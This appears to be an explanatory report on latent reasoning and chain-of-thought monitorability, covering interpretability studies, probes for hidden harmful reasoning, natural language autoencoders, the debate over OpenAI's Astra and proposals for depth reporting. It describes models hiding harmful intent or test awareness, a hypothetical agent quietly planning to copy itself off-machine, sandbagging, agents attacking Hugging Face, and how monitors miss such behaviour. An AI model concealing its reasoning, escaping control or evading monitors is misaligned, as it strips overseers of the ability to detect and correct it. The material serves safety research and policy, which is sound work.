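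This weakness matters because people most need a translation when the model has made a mistake. A failed search can still be a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

Model size also made a difference. When the researchers replaced the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of Coconut's reasoning that they could confirm fell by up to 49 percentage points. The share for CODI changed by no more than 8 points.

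### Readable steps that the answer may not depend on

In their check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe change the question and observe the vector. This shows that the number in the vector depends on the question in the expected way, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on that number, because the model could compute the answer in another way.

Aswal and colleagues trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut but gave it fixed pause tokens instead of its own vectors. The final vector at a pause token isn't passed to any later step, so nothing the logit lens finds there can itself affect the answer. Yet correct intermediate results appeared in these vectors more often overall than in CODI's. The pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of search in ProsQA was just as clear in the control.

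The researchers then removed the vectors or pause tokens and measured accuracy again.

| Model (all based on GPT-2) | ProsQA | ProsQA, removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, with training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut and CODI rely on their vectors for arithmetic but not for ProsQA, which agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's findings. Patching showed the same pattern, since inserting all the saved vectors together restored much of the original answer on arithmetic but had no effect on ProsQA. The last model did better at arithmetic without its vectors, perhaps because its mixed training had also taught it to write out the steps when it had no vectors.

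The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The vectors matter for arithmetic, and they usually contain the expected intermediate results. To test whether the model uses those results, researchers have to replace the vector that holds 30 with one that holds 36 and check whether Carmen's total rises from 70 to 76. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on small latent reasoning models in which such replacements changed the answers as expected.

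In larger models the connection may be looser. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that a simple linear formula could turn the models' vectors into a close match for the activations at the end of each written step. The paper concluded that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning, but removing all of them changed only 10.7% of answers. Inserting the vectors from a different problem changed 2.5%, while inserting a written chain from a different problem changed 95%. The models therefore seem to have reached most of their answers without much help from the vectors.

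Chang and colleagues changed between 21.5% and 24.1% of answers by adjusting an early vector in a direction chosen to favour the correct answer. This shows that the vectors can influence the answer, but not that they normally do.

Developers could also train a decoder together with the model to translate its reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) did this and reports that the decoder recovered every intermediate result in the right order on about half of the questions, more than the logit lens did for any comparison model. When the researchers edited a question to change one intermediate value, the decoded reasoning usually contained the new value, and the answer followed it far more often than in the other models. This is better evidence that the translation is accurate than readability alone, but about half of the questions still had no complete translation.

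### Detecting harmful reasoning with a probe

A monitor may not need a full translation if it only has to detect whether something is wrong. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested this on a GPT-2 model with Coconut's design, trained so that in some cases it reasoned towards harmful actions in its vectors while giving acceptable answers. Ramjee trained linear probes on cases in which the answers differed, then tested them on cases in which the answers looked alike, where guessing would be right half the time.

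The probe on the first vector was right 89.4% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later vector, to 71.2% at the fourth and 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the harmful intention appears early and fades as the vectors come to represent the acceptable answer, and that monitors should therefore concentrate on the first steps.

An accuracy of 89.4% would be too low for routine monitoring. If one chain in 1,000 is harmful and the probe is equally likely to misclassify harmful and harmless chains, it would raise about 106 false alarms for every harmful chain.

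The probe may also have learned to detect traces of a fixed difference between the inputs that set off harmful reasoning and the rest, rather than the reasoning itself. This difference was present both in training and in the test. Ramjee acknowledges that harmful reasoning might look different when it arises without deliberate training, and that the results may not hold for larger models.

### DiffusionGemma's intermediate states

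DiffusionGemma is much larger, and its vectors are easier to read. Engels and colleagues found that keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% worked as well as keeping the eight most likely ones, and left fewer nonsensical tokens.

To find out what the remaining tokens were, they followed the model's answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of the tokens were the same as, or similar in meaning to, a word that ended up no more than ten positions away. Most of what the model passes on is therefore guesses at its final text. The rest could be noise or carry reasoning that nobody has understood.

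Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. Variable transparency means people can understand each intermediate state, and algorithmic transparency means they can work out how the model got from one state to the next. DiffusionGemma does well on variable transparency but less well on algorithmic transparency, because any token on its canvas can influence any other.

In one example, a model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who saw only the finished text would miss a digit that the model had needed. The digit was easy to read in the intermediate states, so a monitor with access to them could have found it.

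On OpenAI's monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor from its finished text as ordinary Gemma 4. Its answers filled many canvases, and the model passes only ordinary text from one canvas to the next, so the tests provide little evidence about longer reasoning within a canvas.

### Small models and known solutions

Latent reasoning in Coconut and CODI may be a compressed form of written reasoning, because both learned from written chains of thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their own results may be a product of this training, so the results may not apply to latent reasoning in general.

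Huginn, the looped transformer, is a useful comparison because it had no written steps to imitate. An earlier version of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's paper cites a study that found evidence against Huginn reasoning in ordered steps. The logit lens also became less meaningful as the model looped more. Huginn is only one small model, but its training is closer to how a company would probably train a large one.

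Arithmetic reasoning is also unusually easy to decode. The researchers knew the solutions, the steps were numbers, and they could predict the effect of changing a question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's method for unknown solutions worked only on 460 selected problems in which every number was different and fitted into a single token. A plan to switch off a failing test contains no such numbers to look for, and nobody knows its steps in advance.

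Coconut and CODI also used short chains of six vectors, compared with the 10,000 latent steps in the earlier example of periodic summaries. A researcher can inspect all six and test most of the possible links between them.

The objection about size applies less to DiffusionGemma, but its design helps keep it readable because each vector it passes on is an average of token vectors and so stays close to the vocabulary. The studies are good evidence that vectors aren't inherently unreadable, but they only weakly suggest that people could read a frontier model that had learned long latent reasoning through reinforcement learning.

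### Turning a vector into sentences

If the logit lens stops working, researchers might use a tool that can describe a vector in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

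1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match.

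The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error from always guessing the average vector. A perfect copy scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Their tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The tool has found things that models left out of their text. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the result of a calculation as 491, although testers had planted an error so that the software it used returned 492. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer, and a separate method of tracing the model's computation supported this. On 10 of 16 test sets, the descriptions of more than 5% of the transcripts showed signs that the model knew it was being tested. On seven of those, the model never mentioned this in its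 text.

### Why a fluent description can be wrong

The main training goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They read well because the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries, made up by another Claude model, of what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. They then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial writing style. A description's fluency is therefore not evidence that it is accurate.

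The tool often gets the topic right and the details wrong. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a historical work the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby positions.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. The descriptions still carried a lot of information about the text, since a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

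The 75% figure shows that people can't take an individual claim at face value. It isn't the share of claims that are false about the vectors themselves, because a vector may contain the model's guess about what comes next, which the source text can't confirm.

### What the round trip can check

Turning the description back into a vector tests the description, because one unrelated to the original vector would produce a poor copy. The test also gives some information about individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the copy more than deleting false ones. The difference was clear on average but unreliable for any single description.

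A false claim can pass the test if it helps the reconstructor identify the vector. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king still points to Korean history. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is built into the method, because an accurate reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the vector, not that its claims are true.

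The test can also fail to reward a true claim. Lek and colleagues give the example of a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor has to return one vector, and its lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the average of all the vectors that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, so μ is zero, just as it is for all four directions together. The error stays at 2, and the verbalizer gains nothing by writing "horizontal".

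In Lek and colleagues' training runs, as reconstructions became more accurate, the descriptions made more unsupported claims and were less well written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used different models and judges, had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Lek and colleagues' alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector along with the description, so a description can help by ruling out some directions. This slowed the growth in unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in useful information.

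Since the tool's verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also scores descriptions with a reconstructor that didn't train with the verbalizer. A private code wouldn't improve this reconstructor's output, although a false detail about the right topic still might.

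Even a truthful description can leave out information a monitor needs. At a score of 0.7, the copy is missing 30% of the variation in the original vector. A decision to disable a test might account for a tiny part of that vector, so a description could omit it and still score well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description reflects something the model uses by editing the description and changing the model's activation to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited description's vector had no effect on this model.

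This is stronger evidence than a good copy, because the test depends on the model's behaviour. However, Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may act like an extra instruction about mice, so the change in the rhyme doesn't prove that the original description was right about the model's plan.

### Using the tool on long latent reasoning

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on models that read and write text, so they could catch many false details by comparing the tool's descriptions with what the model had read. A model that has taken 500 latent steps since its last summary leaves no text from those steps to compare with. Researchers would have to rely more on replacing vectors, which requires a separate experiment for each claim.

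The computation required would be another obstacle. The tool generates about 500 tokens for each vector, so describing 10,000 latent steps would take about 5 million tokens, and each description would cover only one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already consider it impractical to describe every position in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Researchers usually describe a model's internal states at only a sample of positions. In one safety test, they sampled 50 positions from answers that were thousands of tokens long, and the descriptions showed awareness of the test less often than the model's own text did. The model had mentioned the test only in short passages, which the samples mostly missed. A brief decision in a long latent chain would be just as easy to miss, and there would be no written text to reveal it.

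## Whether reasoning should be kept in readable text

If a frontier model did most of its reasoning in vectors, people would lose a record they can read and would have to rely on translations they can't fully check. Many safety researchers therefore want developers to keep reasoning in text. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The most dangerous plans need long serial reasoning.
2. In an ordinary model, long serial reasoning has to pass through text.
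3. Latent or unreadable reasoning removes that need.
4. No other method yet reveals as much about what a model is doing.
5. A move to such reasoning would therefore weaken oversight.

Critics dispute each of the first four claims, and some doubt that readable reasoning can protect anyone for long.

### Whether dangerous plans need long reasoning

A model can do harm without much reasoning, for example by switching off a failing test or copying a password after a single forward pass. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends CoT monitoring on behalf of the large AI developers, but concedes that monitoring will miss harms that don't require complex reasoning. The number of such harms probably grows as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra can already solve many half-hour mathematics problems that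 way.

Defenders of the claim reply that a single bad act is usually easier to notice and undo than a campaign. To take over a company's computers unnoticed, a model would have to find weaknesses, choose an order of attack and adapt when something failed. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a conspiracy that lasted several days. That case fits the claim but doesn't show how much of the planning needed long reasoning.

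Schulz (2025) suggests testing the claim for each model. The developer would first show that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, then show that monitors can detect any dangerous capabilities the chain of thought adds. The first part was easier to believe when models could do little in one pass. For Astra, a developer would need to test planning and sabotage, because mathematics results are not enough to show whether the model is dangerous without its chain of thought.

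### Whether long reasoning has to be visible in the text

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the theory of serial depth to argue that a long computation in an ordinary model has to pass through text. But the text may not reveal what the computation is for, because a model could spread a plan over many short hidden steps and write down only harmless-looking results.

Suppose an agent that maintains a website has the goal of copying itself to another machine. It writes in its reasoning that the backup server has free space, and later that backups run at 2 a.m. Both notes are true and would help with ordinary maintenance. The purpose that connects them may be simple enough for the model to recompute in every forward pass, so it never has to write it down, either openly or in a secret code.

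A monitor that reads all the notes and sees the agent's actions can still check whether the agent has a reason to need the backup times. OpenAI also gave Astra mathematics problems to solve secretly while it did another task. When the problems were too hard to solve without writing, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions always detected the extra work. But the monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, which is much easier to recognise than a note about backups. The test is good evidence that long calculations show up in the text, but weaker evidence that long plans do.

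Models often follow a planted hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so the record is already incomplete. An incomplete record can still expose a persistent problem. If a model reveals a bad intention in 30% of the tasks where it has one, the chance that it reveals nothing in ten such tasks is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This assumes that the tasks are independent, which would not hold for a model that consistently hides its intention. The calculation therefore supports monitoring for careless misbehaviour more than for deliberate concealment.

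### How much latent reasoning would change

Every transformer already reasons in vectors within a single forward pass, so some researchers think looping differs from this only in degree. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but thought a gradual slide towards large numbers of loops would be very bad.

The difference in depth supports that distinction. Looping the layers twice doubles a model's depth, while passing on vectors for 10,000 steps multiplies it by 10,000. A small model that passes on vectors might not use all that depth, but it would no longer have to write down any of its reasoning.

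A harder objection is that reasoning is becoming less monitorable even without latent reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons:

- Models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
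- Better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

None of these requires a new architecture, so keeping the current one wouldn't be enough to preserve monitorability, but it would prevent a much larger loss. An ordinary model that can solve half-hour problems without writing out its reasoning still has to write during longer ones, whereas a model with unlimited latent reasoning might never have to.

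### Whether other tools could replace written reasoning

OpenAI's 2025 tests showed that watching what a model does is a poor substitute for reading its chain of thought. Watching its actions helps least when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a deliberate mistake can look the same as an accidental one.

Monitoring a model's reasoning and monitoring its actions also depend on each other. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that a model able to reason in private could plan its actions carefully enough to look innocent. If nobody watched its actions, it could do something blatant with hardly any planning.

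Tools that read activations may improve. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September 2026 that within a year these tools would be at least as good as CoT monitors in every respect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted it, and added that they might become better than CoT monitors only because the chain of thought had lost its value. Pachocki wants to combine the two methods by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals.

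The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, until interpretability tools offer similar insight, developers prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for serial reasoning. Current tools don't offer that insight, since their descriptions of a model's vectors still contain many unsupported claims. Researchers also check these tools against what models write, so giving up the text too early would make it harder to tell whether a replacement works.

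### The dispute over Astra

Greenblatt made the best-known criticism of Astra before OpenAI released it. Hashim quotes him as saying that the reported use of looping, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt thought the amount of looping was probably limited, but he mainly worried that OpenAI would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. He had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

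Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, OpenAI has not built the kind of model Greenblatt feared most, though his worry about later models still applies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and worked on *AI 2027*, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low. But he warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, according to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026). He urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

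Pachocki calls CoT monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but he also says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress, and says OpenAI will withhold further scaling if necessary. The plan is coherent if OpenAI stops scaling in time, but he doesn't say how low monitorability would have to fall before it did.

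Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, thinks the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety. He thinks protecting it is worthwhile but objects to making readable reasoning a principle, because he believes any strategy that depends on it will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it still works and has no replacement. He also pointed out that researchers can measure how far to trust the chain of thought.

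Achiam's argument is a good reason not to treat a clean chain of thought as proof that a model is safe, but it does little to justify adopting latent reasoning, which would give people even less to check. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls readable reasoning an accidental safety benefit, since developers introduced it to make models more capable. Developers could also drop it to make models more capable.

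### Lower costs and competition

Supporters of deeper models cite cost and capability. Kahn writes that looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of advanced models. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) consider text a poor substitute for depth. They note that frontier models have stayed at around 100 layers since GPT-3, while developers have increased reasoning in text about 10,000-fold.

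In their experiments, greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. They project a gain of 3.1 times at 10²⁶, which would cut the computing bill for a $1 billion training run to about $320 million. The projection is much less certain than the measured gain because it extends the result to runs a million times larger.

Their long-term goal is networks with ten million layers. If each layer took 86 steps, as in the earlier 60-layer example, one pass through such a network would take 860 million steps, more than 16 times the depth of the example with 10,000 latent steps.

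A company would find it hard to refuse savings this large while its rivals accepted them. A developer that keeps reasoning readable gives up all of these savings, while much of the safety benefit goes to everyone else. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about looping becoming normal and rivals extending it.

Rivals could start the same race if they wrongly concluded that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, because they would have less reason to hold back. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent this when he disclosed Astra's approximate depth.

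Companies also have their own reasons to keep reasoning readable. It helps them find faults, and they can't safely give important work to agents they can't supervise. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. This incentive is weakest where an accident would mostly hurt people outside the company.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body could give competitors a common rule. But if it tested only models about to be released, a company could already have spent heavily on an architecture that was hard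 to monitor.

### Reporting opaque serial depth

Redwood Research wants companies to report the depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. It defines near-frontier models as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Companies would state the greatest depth in significant use and the depth of typical models, perhaps as a multiple of the depth of a well-known open model.

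An outside evaluator would verify the figures. It might not need to see the designs, because it could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. This would protect trade secrets better than publishing the architecture, but it would work only if employees knew the facts and felt safe reporting them.

A company can calculate a model's depth before it pays for training, which Sheffield and colleagues count as an advantage over tests of finished models. An outsider could therefore object while the company can still change its plans cheaply.

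Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but its modest depth doesn't show this. Depth doesn't reflect better pretraining, greater control over the chain of thought, or reinforcement learning that makes the text illegible.

Measuring the longest path can also miss communication between models. If one copy of a model gives another its stored keys and values, the second copy receives much of what the first worked out, but the longest path hardly grows. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to say whether their agents share vectors or stored memories.

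It also suggests comparing what models can do without a chain of thought (CoT) with their overall ability. Suppose that in past models the no-CoT score rose by one point for every two points of overall improvement. If a new design raises the overall score by four points, we would expect a no-CoT gain of two. A gain of five would suggest that the design mainly helps hidden reasoning. Unlike depth, this measure would probably have flagged Astra.

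### Capping depth

A cap on the reported number would be hard to choose because nobody knows how much depth a dangerous plan requires. A cap of 20,000 steps would allow the 60-layer model to run its layers three times, for 15,480 steps, but not four times, for 20,640. No evidence suggests that three runs are safe and four are dangerous.

The exact cap matters much less for excluding long latent reasoning. A cap of 50,000 steps would work as well as one of 500,000, because ordinary models fall below both and a model that reasoned for 10,000 latent steps would far exceed both. Depth caps are therefore better for preventing a sudden change of architecture than for deciding how much looping to allow.

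A rule based on depth alone would also need exceptions for models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose score includes steps that do no reasoning. Companies could argue over every exception, and they know more about their designs than a regulator does.

A limit on monitorability itself would be closer to what people care about. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI might undermine human control. Carroll says that agreeing on acceptable levels of monitorability is difficult and that there may not be much time to do it. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to let monitoring degrade beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that its models were aligned. It didn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell when the company has reached it.

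### Disclosing the architecture

Redwood Research also asks each company to publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning. In it, the company would explain how it identifies these architectures, what test results would show that one is still monitorable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Each company would also disclose roughly what share of its research goes into such architectures.

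Outside experts would review the evidence regularly, for example every six months, and run their own experiments. In one type of test, a red team tries to get the model to complete a harmful side task while monitors try to catch it. The team starts with a simple request and, if necessary, trains the model to avoid detection, because the model might otherwise hide how well it can evade monitors.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes a much more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under an agreement between the United States and China, anyone could see almost everything that AI researchers see, including architecture designs, and governments could agree to ban designs that worried them.

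Achiam argues against publishing technical methods because disclosure helps other developers copy advances, so the public benefit would have to be extraordinary to justify it. This is a strong argument against publishing full designs as things stand, but a weaker one against telling an auditor or publishing one approximate number.

The dispute over Astra suggests that even a small disclosure can help. Pachocki's one statement about depth led some critics to soften their judgement within hours, though they had to take his word for it. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, compared the episode to arguing on social media about a public company's finances without audited accounts.

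### Leaving the chain of thought out of training

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". OpenAI has tried to follow a similar rule since its first reasoning model. Pachocki writes that the company hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it, and partly to stop competitors from training on it.

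Companies have broken such rules by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded the chains of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised. A similar accident at Google was more worrying, because the penalty made its model take more shortcuts without mentioning them.

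These accidents suggest that a promise isn't enough without automatic checks on the training software. Outsiders would also need access to training records, because they can't tell from a finished model whether anyone graded its reasoning.

The rule removes only one cause of unreadable or misleading reasoning, so even perfect compliance might not be enough. Astra became harder to monitor, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum also allows exceptions where supervising the reasoning would improve safety more than monitoring it would.

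### What companies and governments had adopted by December 2026

| Proposal | Closest known step | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report opaque serial depth | Pachocki's statement about Astra and GPT-4 | A published method, regular reports and an outside check |
| Cap depth | OpenAI's promise to limit the loss of monitoring | A number, and any direct limit on depth |
| Disclose architecture or monitorability | OpenAI's published test results for Astra, and reporting under the EU's code of practice | Public detail about the design |
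| Keep training off the chain of thought | OpenAI's and Google's own policies | Independent verification |

By early December, there was no clear public sign that any large developer had accepted Redwood Research's full proposal or that any government had capped depth. A company may have agreed to some of this privately. The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations are the closest to a shared industry position, but they set no threshold and let developers weigh monitorability against other goals.

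The European Union has gone furthest on reporting. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to assess and report monitorability. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice turns that request into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The filing gives the office information it can act on, but it doesn't by itself require a company to keep its model's reasoning readable.

Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that was still not law in early December. State laws already require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they don't specify what evidence developers must keep. Under those laws, a company could therefore report an attack by its agents without having to keep the chains of thought that would explain it.
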